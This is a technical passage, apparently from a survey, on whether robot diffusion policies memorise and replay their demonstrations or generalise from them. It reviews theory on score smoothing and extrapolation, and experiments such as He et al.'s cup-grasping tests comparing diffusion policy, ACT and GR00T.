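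Blending becomes more complicated when one observation has several valid actions. In a toy dataset, Pfrommer and colleagues placed the output near −1 for observation 0, and near either 0 or 1 for observation 1. Between the two observations, a small trained network behaved much like a formula that mixes the denoising directions. This mixture generally doesn't correspond to removing noise from any fixed set of actions. As a result, two standard ways of generating outputs can give different results even though they should agree in theory. One adds fresh noise at each step and the other does not.

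Pfrommer and colleagues measured how far trained networks depart from true denoising on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and paths through a maze. The maze task is closest to a robot policy, because the network receives a starting point and produces a path of 64 points to the centre. The departures appeared in all three tasks and were largest where the two ways of generating outputs disagreed most. On the digits, larger networks reduced them only slightly, and more training data sometimes increased them. These results fit the smoothness account but do not test it directly, because the measure detects departures from denoising whatever their cause.

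### Copying parts of examples

Networks may also fail to learn the exact score. Kamb and Ganguli attribute this to the architecture of convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter at every position in an image. Unlike the exact score, these networks are local, meaning that the update to each pixel depends only on a patch of pixels around it, and translationally equivariant, meaning that shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount.

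Kamb and Ganguli derived the best possible score for a network with these restrictions. It has the same softmax form, but each pixel has its own weights, computed by comparing the patch around it with patches from the training images. With locality alone, the score moves each patch towards training patches at the same position, so distant parts of the picture can copy different training images. With equivariance as well, the training patches can come from any position. Equivariance without locality would add little, because the output would be a shifted copy of a whole training image.

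The simplest example has two training images, one all black and one all white. The exact score can only produce these two. With patches of 3 by 3 pixels, the local formula can produce any image in which each pixel has the majority colour of the patch around it. The number of such images grows exponentially with image size. The network is still copying at the scale of patches, even though the whole image is new.

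The theory predicts individual outputs well. Kamb and Ganguli gave the formula and the trained networks the same starting noise on four image datasets and compared the results using r², which is 1 for a perfect match. For the best network on each dataset, the median r² was between 0.94 and 0.96. They first had to set the formula's patch size by measuring the trained networks, where patches shrank as denoising progressed. Small patches late in the process also explain why some generated clothes had three sleeves or trouser legs, since each part of the image was then denoised without information from distant parts. For a network with attention layers, which connect distant parts of an image, the median r² fell to 0.77, compared with 0.48 for the exact score.

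All of this evidence comes from images, and Kamb and Ganguli did not test actions. Some diffusion policies also use convolutions over the time steps of an action chunk, so they could in principle join the beginning of one demonstration to the end of another. But a chunk is often only one or two dozen steps long, and the same restriction would not apply to a network that takes in the whole chunk at once.

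### Smoothness in the noisy action

In the example with two stored actions, the target tanh(a/σ²) has a slope of 1/σ² at a = 0, where σ is the noise level. The slope is 1 at σ = 1, 25 at σ = 0.2 and 400 at σ = 0.05, so the switch between the two actions becomes more abrupt as the noise level falls. A network must learn this abrupt switch to copy the actions exactly. Neural networks tend to learn smooth functions more easily than abrupt ones, so they may learn a more gradual switch instead.

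Scarvelis and colleagues, whose work Mishra and Manchester build on, imitated this tendency without a network. Their method adds small random shifts to the noisy action, computes the target for each shifted copy and averages the results. Suppose the noisy action is 0.2, the noise level is 0.2 and the shifts have a standard deviation τ of 0.5. About 66% of the shifted copies stay above zero and have a target near +1, while the other 34% have a target near −1. The average target is therefore about 0.31 instead of +1.

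If denoising continues until the noise vanishes, the action settles where it equals its own averaged target. In this example, that point is about ±0.94, close to a stored action, but if τ is 1, it is 0, halfway between the two stored actions. A little smoothing therefore produces near-copies, while a lot brings back the average and the collision with the pillar. Mishra and Manchester found both effects when they varied τ. They argue that a weighted average of robot actions is often a reasonable action, whereas averaging images directly is not enough to generate good ones. Their argument is plausible for small differences in reach, but not for the two detours round the pillar.

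Smoothing over the noisy action can blend two actions that belong to the same observation. Pfrommer and colleagues instead assume smoothness across observations, which can blend actions from different observations, such as reaches for cups at 20 and 30 cm, even if the network reproduces both demonstrations exactly.

*Expressivity and Statistical Trade-offs in Diffusion Policy Learning* (Vu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) derives a limit on how precisely a smooth diffusion policy can produce a chosen action. It measures smoothness by K, the largest rate at which the policy's denoising direction may change as the noisy action changes. The smallest achievable mean squared distance from the chosen action is proportional to 1/K. In the paper's construction, with a one-dimensional action and random noise of constant strength 1, it is about 1/(2K). The typical error is then 0.1 for K = 50 and 0.01 for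 K = 5,000, so a tenfold gain in precision requires a rate limit a hundred times higher.

This result is about policies, not images, but it has limited bearing on copying in behaviour cloning. Vu and colleagues study training by reward, where the chosen action is the best one available and need not be in any dataset. The lower limit also depends on noise that continues at full strength until the last step. Many diffusion policies reduce the noise to zero or add none, so they can be more precise than the limit suggests.

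### Stopping before a full fit

Training may end before a network learns the exact score, even if it could eventually do so. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) trained networks on 128 to 32,768 small greyscale photographs of faces and tracked when copying began. They counted a generated face as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest.

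For a network with 4 million parameters, the quality of the generated faces stopped improving after about 100,000 training steps, regardless of dataset size. Copying began later, after about 300 steps per training image. At that rate, it would begin after about 300,000 steps with 1,024 images and nearly 10 million with 32,768. With fewer than about 330 images, copying would begin before quality peaked, so stopping at peak quality would not avoid it.

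Bonnaire and colleagues found that copying began later with more data even when they used the whole dataset at every step, so the delay can't be explained by the network seeing each image less often. Their explanation is that the exact score at low noise has many abrupt switches between training images, and that the network learns a smooth function close to the score of the wider population of faces before it learns these switches. They confirmed the two stages mathematically in a simplified network with a fixed random first layer. Wider networks went through both stages sooner. If the dataset is large enough for the size of the network, the network can't represent all the switches and won't copy however long it trains.

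These results are for faces and artificial data, and they don't transfer easily to robots. A set of 100 demonstrations contains thousands of observation-action pairs, but successive pairs within a demonstration are very similar, so it is unclear how many independent examples the set amounts to. The networks also generated faces from noise alone, while a policy's actions depend on an observation. A policy should usually reproduce the demonstrated action at a demonstrated observation, and the open question is how it acts at a new one.

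He and colleagues tried stopping early when training a diffusion policy for a robot. They held back a third of their data and tracked the error on it during training. That error was lowest at around step 650, but the policy still couldn't reproduce the demonstrated actions then, with a mean squared error of about 1,800 on the training set. They conclude that a diffusion policy must overfit to produce accurate movements. One possible explanation is that the dataset was too small for there to be any good time to stop. Another is that held-out error is a poor guide to when a policy is ready, as it was in the door-opening experiment, where two embeddings with similar held-out errors had very different success rates.

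### Network size and dataset size

He and colleagues illustrate the combined effect of network size and dataset size with a toy experiment. They sampled points from the outline of a star and trained diffusion models to generate more. The sizes differ between versions of their work. In the May 2025 version, the small network had about 146 parameters and the large one about 9.5 million, and the datasets contained 20 and 100,000 points.

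| | 20 training points | 100,000 training points |
|---|---|---|
| About 146 parameters | Erratic outputs | Roughly a hexagon |
| About 9.5 million parameters | Outputs on the training points | The full star |

The small network couldn't represent the star even with plenty of data. The large network copied its training points when it had few and traced the whole outline when it had many. He et al. group diffusion policies with the large network trained on few points, since they typically have over 100 million parameters and learn from 50 to 200 demonstrations.

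In a later version for a workshop at the robotics conference CoRL 2025, He and colleagues give about 400 parameters for the small network and 3,000 points for the small dataset, and their project page repeats these numbers. The earlier version with 20 points demonstrates copying more clearly, because 20 points leave wide gaps along the outline and it is easy to see whether a model fills them. With 3,000 points, the gaps are so narrow that a model that copies would look almost the same in a plot as one that has learned the outline.

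Even a large network trained on few points didn't always copy them. In similar experiments with an ellipse, a rectangle and a heart, He and colleagues found that such a network could fill in short stretches where the training points were close together, such as segments of the ellipse. Across wider gaps, it reproduced individual training points. This result matches the theory of smoothing, in which nearby points blend easily while distant ones stay separate, and suggests that the spacing of the examples matters more than their total number.

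The experiment has no observations, so it shows how a model fills gaps between stored outputs but not how a policy acts when an observation falls between stored ones. Pfrommer et al.'s argument also applies here, because a policy could reproduce every demonstrated action and still blend those actions at a new observation. He et al. also judged the results from plots and did not report how close the outputs were to the training points.

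Robot actions can be structured like the star's outline. For example, if two arms carry one object, their hands must stay a fixed distance apart, so the valid positions form a thin surface in the space of all possible positions. Rogel Garcia, Kyaw and Kelly (2026), in *Exploring the Intrinsic Geometry of Diffusion Models with Constrained Inverse Kinematics*, note that most of the evidence that diffusion models learn such surfaces comes from natural images, where the true surface is unknown. Foland and five co-authors (2025) studied a pick-and-place task with two arms and found that diffusion policies learned only a coarse approximation of the surface. Exact copies of demonstrated actions would stay as close to the surface as the demonstrations did, so if the policies strayed further, they were not copying exactly. Either blending or imprecise denoising could have caused them to stray.

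## Theory and tests of networks outside their training data

With the cup at 45 cm, a policy that copies reaches 35 cm and a policy that continues a straight line reaches 54.5 cm, although both can fit the demonstrations perfectly. Researchers have found two main patterns in trained networks this far from their data. Some continue in a straight line, and others drift towards a constant output, often close to the average of the training outputs. The pattern depends on the network and on how the input differs from the training examples.

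### What counts as outside

When each observation is one number, the convex hull of the demonstrations is the interval from the smallest to the largest, which is 10 to 30 cm for the cups. In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) count any input outside the hull as extrapolation. They argue that, by this definition, networks almost always extrapolate once the data have more than about 100 dimensions.

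A rough calculation shows why. Suppose there are 100 stored observations, each with d components that vary independently. A new value of one component falls outside the stored range only if it is the largest or smallest of all 101 values, which has a probability of 2/101, or about 2%. The probability that a new observation is in range on every component is therefore (99/101)ᵈ, which is 82% for 10 components, 14% for 100 and about two in a billion for 1,000. The chance of landing in the hull is lower still, because the hull excludes the corners of the box that these ranges form.

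Balestriero and colleagues cite a theorem by Bárány and Füredi about points spread evenly through a ball. In high dimensions, a new point is likely to lie inside the convex hull of the examples only if there are more than 2^(d/2)/d examples, where d is the number of dimensions. That is about 670,000 examples for 50 dimensions and 11 trillion for 100. The geometric reason, given in the appendix to *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020), is that the volume of high-dimensional shapes concentrates near their boundary. In a 100-dimensional ball, 99.4% of the volume lies in the outermost 5% of the radius.

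Images are far more structured than random points, and a few underlying variables may account for most of their variation, but this structure doesn't place new images inside the hull of the training images. For example, a single angle describes any point on a circle, but a new point on the circle still lies outside the polygon that connects the stored ones. In simulations, Balestriero and colleagues found that the chance of a new point falling inside the hull depended on the dimension of the smallest flat space containing all the data, not on the number of underlying variables.

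Embeddings don't solve the problem either. Balestriero and colleagues took 512-dimensional embeddings from a network trained on ImageNet, picked some of the dimensions at random, and counted how many test images fell inside the convex hull of the training images in those dimensions.

| Test images inside the hull | 10 numbers | 20 numbers | 30 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95% | 52% | 14% |
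| CIFAR-10 | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 90% | 26% | 1% |

Networks classify ordinary test images well even though these usually lie outside the hull of the training data, so being outside the hull can't be what makes them fail. Bonnasse-Gahot disputes part of this in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks* (2022), having found most test examples inside the hull after compressing the activity of a network's last hidden layer into a few dimensions. However, compression can make points appear to be inside the hull when they aren't. Balestriero and colleagues applied eight standard compression methods to the corners of a high-dimensional cube, none of which lies in the hull of the others, and the resulting pictures wrongly suggested interpolation. Both sides agree that being inside the hull is a poor guide to how well a network generalises.

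The distinction between interpolation and extrapolation therefore needs another basis. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) uses the support of the training distribution, the region training inputs can come from. *Extrapolation and Spectral Bias of Neural Nets with Hadamard Product* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) notes that this definition and the one based on the hull don't fully agree. A new photograph from the same camera is usually outside the hull but inside the support. If demonstrators only placed cups at 10–12 cm and 28–30 cm, a cup at 20 cm is inside the hull but outside the support.

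The hull remains useful for actions, because no copy or average of the stored actions can lie outside theirs.

### Why the training data leave the answer open

Many rules can fit the same examples but differ outside them. In *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) compare sin x with a polynomial that stays within 1.1% of it between −π and π but diverges sharply outside that range. They trained a network on sin x between −π and π. Its error was 0.3% in that range and 156% between π and 3π. When they gave the same network sin x and cos x as inputs instead of x, the error was 0.3% in both ranges. These inputs repeat every 2π, so the inputs between π and 3π matched those in the training range.

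Noise makes it harder to choose between rules. Let ε be the typical gap between two rules within the training range, σ the noise in the outputs and n the number of examples. Aguilar and colleagues prove that no test on these examples can guarantee a probability above Φ(√n ε/2σ) of identifying the right rule, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With 100 examples, a gap of 0.01 and noise of 0.1, the limit is 69%, compared with 50% for guessing. The limit also applies to checking the error on held-out examples from the same range. Examples from just outside the range are more informative because the gap between the rules grows there.

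A good choice of inputs isn't always enough, because the outcome also depends on how the model continues past the data. Taking logarithms of both input and output turns x² into a straight line. With training data between 1 and 2, linear regression on the logarithms had an error of 3.2% between 2 and 10, while a neural network trained on the same logarithms had an error of 83%.

### Continuing in a straight line

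In a network with one input and one hidden layer of ReLU units, the output bends only where a unit switches on or off. Past the last switching point, the output is a straight line. Deeper ReLU networks and those with many inputs also become linear far enough along any direction, because they divide the input space into a finite number of regions and are linear in each.

This argument guarantees a straight line eventually, but not near the data. The theorem of Xu and colleagues adds a rate. Starting from the origin, move a distance t in a direction v, and then a further distance h. As t grows,

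[f(tv + hv) − f(tv)] / h → β,

where the slope β depends on the direction and the training data but not on h. The difference from this final slope shrinks at least as fast as a constant divided by t. The proof assumes a two-layer ReLU network trained on squared error, with the infinite width and tiny steps that keep the neural tangent kernel constant. Wu and colleagues extend linear extrapolation to fully connected networks of any depth.

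Ordinary networks behave similarly. Xu and colleagues trained networks with various depths, widths, learning rates and batch sizes, and fitted straight lines to their outputs outside the training range. The lines always explained more than 99% of the variation. The networks therefore failed to extrapolate quadratics, cosines and square roots. With suitable settings, they did extrapolate a sum of absolute values, which is linear in every direction from the origin.

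Whether a network extrapolates even a linear function correctly depends on its training inputs. Xu and colleagues prove that a network in this setting learns a linear function everywhere if it has enough training inputs and they cover all directions. In their experiments, errors were much larger when some input variables were always positive or one never changed. Similarly, if every demonstration uses a table of the same height, the data don't determine how the robot's action should change on a higher table, even if the correct change is simple.

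*Ridgeless Interpolation with Shallow ReLU Networks in 1D* (Hanin, 2021) identifies the line for networks with one input and one hidden layer. Among those that fit the examples exactly, the networks with the smallest weights continue the line through the last two examples. This rule gave 54.5 cm for the cup. Hanin's measure of weight size leaves out the biases and a separate linear term, and no one has proved that gradient descent finds these networks.

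Pastore and Carnini (2020), in *Extrapolating from neural network models*, trained a network of eight ReLU units on x² between 0 and 1. Between 1 and 2, its output was close to a straight line and fell increasingly far below the curve. They also trained 100 networks on different random subsets of the data and used the spread of their outputs as an error bar. The error bars widened quickly past 1, but the true curve fell outside them at about 1.25. Disagreement between networks can therefore understate the error, because networks that all extrapolate in nearly straight lines can be wrong in the same direction.

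### Drifting to a constant

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023), the outputs did not grow. The hypothesis is that, as high-dimensional inputs become less like the training data, predictions move towards the optimal constant solution, the single output that gives the lowest average training loss when used for every input. This is the mean of the training outputs for squared error and the share of each class in the training data for cross-entropy.

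Kang and colleagues tested this on eight datasets, with convolutional networks for images and a transformer for text. In one test, they trained a network on photographs and evaluated it on sketches and artistic renditions of the same kinds of object. Other tests used blurred faces, skin images from patients in other countries, and product reviews by new users. To measure how unusual each test set was, they trained a simple classifier to separate it from the training set. The score is 0.5 if the two are indistinguishable and 1 if the classifier separates them perfectly. They also measured the distance between the network's predictions and the best constant prediction.

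The predictions generally moved closer to the constant as the score rose, with all three loss functions tested. One of these losses trains a network to predict a variance as well as a mean, and the predicted variance increased on unusual inputs, so the outputs were not simply shrinking towards zero. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that a test set containing only one distinctive kind of training image also gets a high score, even though the network may handle it well.

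In their explanation, a trained layer responds strongly to the directions that training inputs occupy. Unusual inputs align less well with those directions, so their signal shrinks from layer to layer until the biases, which are the same for every input, mostly determine the output. For example, suppose a network computes 4 + 5(u · x), where u is a direction of length 1. Training inputs of length 1 that point along u or directly against it give outputs of 9 and −1, which average 4. An unusual input of the same length at 80 degrees to u gives 4 + 5 × 0.17, or about 4.9.

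Measurements on MNIST and CIFAR-10 support both parts. As the images were rotated further or made noisier, the later layers' signals shrank, and a smaller share of them lay in the directions the next layer responds to most. When Kang and colleagues set the signal in a late layer to zero, the output was close to the best constant. Their proofs cover simplified ReLU networks that choose between two classes. In that setting, the final bias matches the best constant only if the examples closest to the decision boundary have the same mix of classes as the whole training set.

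There are exceptions, because an unusual input can still contain a feature to which the network responds strongly. Images that Kang and colleagues altered to fool a digit classifier produced larger signals and moved the predictions away from the constant. A network that estimated age from faces drifted towards the constant on blurred images but not on images with scattered bright and dark pixels, for which it predicted higher ages. Kang and colleagues suggest that it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles.

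The constant can also come from only part of the training data. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) describes experiments with multiple-choice questions. In the training data, the correct answers to familiar questions were spread evenly over A to D, while those to unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. On new unfamiliar questions, the models defaulted to the answer distribution of the unfamiliar training examples rather than that of the whole set.

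Even a network that uses stored examples directly can give a constant prediction far from them. TabPFN is a pretrained network that takes a table of examples as part of its input and compares each new query with them. Aguilar and colleagues found that its outputs stayed within the range of the stored outputs. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) proves that such a model gives the same prediction for every very distant query if it weights all stored examples almost equally for those queries. In the closed-form diffusion policy of the previous section, distance instead concentrated the weight on the nearest demonstration.

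### When each pattern occurs

Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) argue in *Exactness at Inference* that the two findings apply to different networks. Outputs grow without limit in networks that predict an unbounded number from a few inputs and have no normalisation layers, which rescale the activity inside a network to a standard range. A constant output is more likely when the outputs must be probabilities and so can't exceed 1, when the network has normalisation layers, or when it has high-dimensional inputs whose signals shrink.

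There is good evidence that normalisation can stop the growth. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, prove that an infinitely wide network trained to convergence has a bounded average output, however far the input is from the training data, if it contains at least one layer normalisation. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a layer's activity and divides by its standard deviation. In tests on a sine wave, a line and a quadratic, small networks without it continued the trend at the edge of the data, while the outputs of networks with it soon levelled off. When trained on small proteins and tested on larger ones, normalised networks explained 50% of the variation in the target, compared with 31% for the plain network, although the two were almost equal on small proteins.

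The drift doesn't require normalisation, though. Kang and colleagues repeated their measurements on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks without any normalisation and found similar trends. The theorem of Ziomek and colleagues limits how large the output can become but doesn't determine where it settles, so a bounded output need not be the average of the training outputs.

The kind of change in the input probably also matters. Xu and colleagues study inputs that grow along a fixed direction. In a ReLU network without biases, doubling every input exactly doubles the output. Kang and colleagues mostly rotate, blur or restyle images, which changes the input's direction more than its size. The same network's output could therefore grow linearly as an image gets brighter and drift to a constant as the objects in it become less familiar. Camera pixels have a maximum brightness, which limits how large a robot's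 image inputs can get, but measurements such as a target position have no such limit.

The type of unit also affects how a network extrapolates. Rocha and colleagues trained three small networks on x² between −3 and 3. Beyond x = 3, a ReLU network should continue at about the curve's slope at that edge, following roughly 6x − 9. A network of sigmoid units, whose outputs have upper and lower limits, levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other. Both values are above the training outputs, which average about 3 and reach 9 at the edges. A network of GELU units, a smooth variant of ReLU common in language models, grew linearly on both sides. At x = 200 it gave about 1,100, where the true value is 40,000.

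Rocha and colleagues see both patterns as results of one shortcoming. They argue that a network generalises outside its training distribution only if what it computes has the same structure as the process that generated the data. Their example of success is |x|, which consists of two straight lines. A ReLU network trained on a range that includes the corner extends the function beyond that range with almost no error. Their account explains well why the same network succeeds on |x| and fails on x². But it requires exact correctness, while a policy usually needs only an action close enough to complete the task. A straight-line approximation may be good enough for a cup at 32 cm but useless for one at 45 cm.

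### A comparison on x squared

Suppose the training examples are the squares of the whole numbers from −3 to 3, which are 9, 4, 1, 0, 1, 4 and 9, and the test input is 5. The nearest training input is 3, so copying its output gives 9. The line through the last two examples, 4 at x = 2 and 9 at x = 3, has a slope of 5, so continuing it to x = 5 gives 9 + 5 × 2 = 19. The constant that minimises squared error on the training examples is their mean, 28/7 = 4.

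| Rule | At 4 (truth 16) | At 5 (truth 25) | At 10 (truth 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the nearest example | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Continue the last segment | 14 | 19 | 44 |
| Return the best constant | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The straight line does best here, but only because x² keeps rising. If the true function were x² up to 3 and 9 beyond that, copying would be right at 5, the straight line would be 10 too high, and the constant would be 5 too low.

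One output is also weak evidence of which rule a network follows. If a network fits the example at 3 and drifts towards the constant 4, its output changes gradually, so near the example it is still close to 9 and looks like copying. Testing several inputs at increasing distances from the example would separate the rules, because copying stays at 9, the line climbs by 5 per unit and the drift approaches 4.

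The three errors have different consequences for a policy. Copying repeats the action from the edge of the demonstrations. The arm can carry out this movement, since the demonstrator performed it, but the movement may not suit the new scene. Copying may still work if each action is a small step towards the cup rather than a complete reach, because each step brings the hand nearer and the policy then takes a new observation.

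A policy that continues the line still responds to where the cup is. The response may be too strong or too weak, and nothing in the rule limits its size. Far enough from the training examples, the policy could command a movement that the arm can't make safely. An overshoot can also lead to compounding error.

A regression policy that returns the best constant reaches (12 + 22 + 35)/3 = 23 cm wherever the cup is, so new observations can't correct it. If its actions are small steps and the demonstrations contain as many steps left as right, the average is close to zero and the robot stalls. The average can also be an action that no demonstrator would take, such as driving into the pillar.

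A network's constant prediction can be made safe by design. Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict the reward for naming each of ten classes, with 1 point for a correct answer, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Naming a class without using the image scores 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5 on average, so the best constant prediction makes abstaining the better choice. As images became noisier, the system abstained more often. A standard classifier almost never did, because abstaining was never the correct label in its training data. A robot policy could in principle have a similar default, such as stopping, but ordinary behaviour cloning provides one only if the demonstrations do. Kang and colleagues leave imitation learning to future work.

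Reverting to a constant would look different in a diffusion policy. Even if the network ignored the observation, it would still receive the noisy action, so the policy would end near one of the demonstrated actions, not at their average. Reversion could therefore look like retrieval, which is one possible explanation for a diffusion policy's fallback actions on strange images.

Robot policies often fail outside their training data. *Bilinear Flow Policy* (Jung, Sangeetha and colleagues, 2026) tested policies on goals outside the demonstrations in five simulated manipulation tasks. A standard policy that samples its actions succeeded in about 30% of trials, while a policy that retrieves a training example and models how the new situation differs from it succeeded in 79%. The two policies performed similarly on familiar goals. The success rates alone don't show whether the standard policy failed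 because it copied training examples, extrapolated along a badly fitted line or drifted towards familiar actions.

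## Experiments comparing a policy's actions with its demonstrations

He et al. tested their lookup-table account by comparing a diffusion policy's actions directly with its demonstrations. They wanted to explain why diffusion policies control robots well even though they appear to overfit, which means fitting the training examples so closely that performance on new ones suffers. These policies learn from few demonstrations, and researchers typically keep training them until the error is low on the training data and high on held-out data, which is the classic sign of overfitting.

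They argue that copying can be enough if the robot keeps taking new observations, because each one can lead it to copy a chunk from a different demonstration. The robot can therefore react when someone moves the cup, even if it copies every chunk from a demonstration. Successive copied chunks can also form a path that no demonstrator took, so researchers have to compare single predictions, rather than whole runs, with the demonstrations.

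### Thirty cups and an empty square

The main experiment used a real robot arm that grasped a cup. He and colleagues recorded 30 demonstrations, each with the cup in a different place, so that different routes to the same position could not complicate the results. The positions were evenly spaced over the workspace, except for a square in the middle that they left empty. The policy received images from a fixed camera and from a camera on the robot's wrist.

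The researchers first confirmed that the policy could reproduce the 30 demonstrations. They then ran four kinds of test and wrote down what they would expect from a policy that generalises.

| Test | Expected if the policy generalises |
|---|---|
| Cup midway between training positions | A blend of the neighbouring actions |
| Cup moved slowly across the empty square | Some blending, with worse actions in the middle |
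| Cup moved out of the fixed camera's view | Actions that get steadily worse |
| Distractors in the scene | Worse actions as distractors increase, and erratic ones for the strangest images |

The distractors included a roll of tape, a hammer and changes in lighting. In the most extreme cases, a picture of a cat or a dog replaced the fixed camera's image.

He and colleagues report that all four expectations were wrong, and that the policy almost exactly reproduced a training action sequence in every case. When the cup was between four training positions, the output closely matched a demonstration from one of those positions. When given strange images, the policy seemed to fall back on the same one or two demonstrations, even when they didn't match the cup's position.

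### The similarity score

To measure copying, He and colleagues defined a similarity score. Let τ be the policy's action sequence, τ₁ the closest demonstrated sequence and τ₂ the second closest. If s is the average distance between matching points on two sequences, the score is

S = 1 − s(τ, τ₁) / s(τ₁, τ₂).

An exact copy of τ₁ scores 1. An output halfway between τ₁ and τ₂ scores 0.5, because it is half as far from τ₁ as τ₂ is. The score is negative if the output is further from τ₁ than τ₂ is.

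The three cup demonstrations from the first section, with reaches of 12, 22 and 35 cm, show how the score works for different rules. Here, a single reach represents a whole sequence.

| Rule | Output | Distance to closest reach | Gap to second closest | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy, cup at 24 cm | 22 cm | 0 | 10 cm | 1 |
| Average the two nearest, cup at 24 cm | 27.2 cm | 5.2 cm | 13 cm | 0.6 |
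| Copy, cup at 45 cm | 35 cm | 0 | 13 cm | 1 |
| Continue the line, cup at 45 cm | 54.5 cm | 19.5 cm | 13 cm | −0.5 |
| Always return the mean | 23 cm | 1 cm | 10 cm | 0.9 |

The formula doesn't include the cup's position, so copying the 35 cm reach for a cup at 45 cm scores a perfect 1, although the hand stops 10 cm short. He et al. state that the score measures recall and that a useless action can score highly.

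The last row is a false positive. The policy ignores the cup and always returns the mean of the demonstrations, which scores 0.9 because it lies close to one of them. The empty square makes this mistake less likely in the real experiment, because the average of 30 reaches spread around the square should end inside it, away from all the demonstrations.

The score also depends on how far apart the demonstrations are. An output 5 mm from its closest demonstration scores 0.9 if the gap between that demonstration and the next is 50 mm, but 0.5 if the gap is 10 mm. A policy that always blends the two closest demonstrations can also score quite well. If every mixture is equally likely, its scores range from 0.5 to 1 and average 0.75.

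### Scores in simulation

He and colleagues repeated the analysis on two simulated tasks from Robomimic, a standard set of manipulation tasks. In Can, the robot moves a can from one table to another, and in Square it places a square ring on a peg. Each policy learned from 196 demonstrations, with four more held out. The average score was 0.88 in Can, with an average deviation of 2.0 mm from the closest demonstration. In Square, the averages were 0.82 and 4.4 mm.

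Dividing each deviation by one minus the score roughly estimates the gap between neighbouring demonstrations, about 17 mm in Can and 24 mm in Square. Because the demonstrations were this close together, a deviation of a few millimetres is weaker evidence of copying than it may seem. The score of 0.82 is also not far above the 0.75 that random blends of two neighbours would average. These results favour copying, but less strongly than the tests with the cup between training positions do.

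### Comparison with ACT and GR00T

The ICLR 2026 machine-learning conference version of *Demystifying Robot Diffusion Policies* compares the diffusion policy with ACT, a transformer that predicts action chunks, and GR00T, a vision-language-action model with extensive pretraining. All three were trained on the same data. The diffusion policy mostly replayed demonstrations and was surprisingly robust on unfamiliar inputs. ACT and GR00T both interpolated between demonstrations, but on unfamiliar inputs ACT was brittle and GR00T was robust. On their conference slides, He and colleagues describe GR00T's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs as a mix of interpolation and memorisation.

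Paper Notes' *Demystifying Robot Diffusion Policies*, a third-party summary of the conference version, lists the scores against the closest demonstration.

| Test | Diffusion policy | ACT | GR00T |
|---|---|---|---|
| In distribution | 0.935 | 0.465 | 0.783 |
| Distractors | 0.837 | 0.278 | 0.798 |
| Across the empty square | 0.690 | 0.406 | 0.725 |
| Out of range at the side | 0.838 | 0.428 | 0.463 |
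| Out of range at the back | 0.875 | 0.355 | 0.745 |

Paper Notes also reports scores above 0.96 for the diffusion policy on two further simulated tasks, Tool Hang and Transport.

The diffusion policy has the highest score in every test except the one across the empty square, where GR00T is slightly ahead. The diffusion policy's score of 0.690 there doesn't fit well with the statement that it almost exactly reproduced a demonstration in every case. That average could come from 38% exact copies and 62% halfway blends, or from every output missing its closest demonstration by 31% of the gap. Scores for each cup position would show whether the policy jumps from one demonstration to another as the cup crosses the square or moves gradually between them.

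ACT's low scores are also hard to interpret. An output on the line between its two closest demonstrations scores at least 0.5, and all of ACT's average scores are below that. Blending more than two demonstrations could explain this. If the cup is at the centre of a square of four training positions, and the policy averages all four reaches, the output is 0.71 side lengths from each of them and scores about 0.29. But an imprecise policy, or one that has drifted away from all the demonstrations, can get the same score.

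ACT scored only 0.465 even in distribution, which in the slides includes both the training positions and the positions between them. A policy that fits its data and interpolates between examples should score close to 1 at the training positions, so either the positions in between lowered the average considerably or ACT didn't fit the demonstrations closely.

The three policies also differ in several ways, including architecture and pretraining, so we can't tell from this comparison whether diffusion causes the copying. GR00T also generates actions by removing noise in several steps, yet He and colleagues found that it interpolates. Its pretraining is a plausible reason, but testing this would require the same model without pretraining.

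### Which tests distinguish copying from generalising

Any accurate policy should score near 1 at a training position, because the demonstrated action is the correct one. The same is true of many of the distractor tests. In one set, He and colleagues left the cup at a training position and changed the rest of the scene in seven ways. The diffusion policy reproduced the right demonstration in five of the seven. A policy that had learned to ignore distractors such as hammers and shadows would have done the same, with or without a lookup table.

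The other two scenes are more informative, because the policy replayed a demonstration that was wrong for the cup's position. He and colleagues call this falling back. It could be retrieval, or the network could be ignoring the strange image and denoising towards some demonstrated action.

If the policy ignored its observation and followed the exact score, all 30 demonstrations would be equally likely, and the chance of seeing at most two different ones in five runs would be about 1 in 1,900. The runs followed only one or two demonstrations, which counts against this possibility, although a trained network might favour some demonstrations for other reasons. The wrist camera may also have influenced the policy's choice, because the cat and dog replaced only the fixed camera's image. Showing the same picture with the cup in several places would test whether the choice still depended on the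 cup's position.

This test of extrapolation is useful when the cup is beyond the training positions but still visible, because a policy that copies its demonstrations will then reach a different distance from one that continues the trend across them. Moving the cup out of view is a poor test, because once neither camera shows the cup, even a policy that extrapolates perfectly from visible cups has no information about how far to reach.

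The strongest evidence for copying comes from the cups placed between training positions. The cups were visible and the rest of the scene was familiar, so blending the actions for neighbouring positions would have been reasonable, but the policy copied those for one neighbour. The demonstrations were deliberately sparse, though, with 30 positions for the whole workspace. In the toy experiment with points on a star and other shapes, the same research group found copying across wide gaps and some blending across narrow ones. He et al. acknowledge testing only small datasets and suggest that policies may start to generalise their actions as datasets grow.

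Copied outputs also don't prove that the network looks up stored demonstrations. A network could learn a function with a flat step around each demonstration, so that all cups near one training position produce the same reach. Its outputs would match those of a lookup table, but it wouldn't need to compare the current image with stored ones. Failures that two policies share are also inconclusive. Mishra and Manchester found that their closed-form policy, which does use the stored demonstrations, got stuck in loops on a block-pushing task when the block was in the top left quarter of the screen, and so did a trained diffusion policy. The two policies may work alike, or the demonstrations may have been unhelpful in that area.

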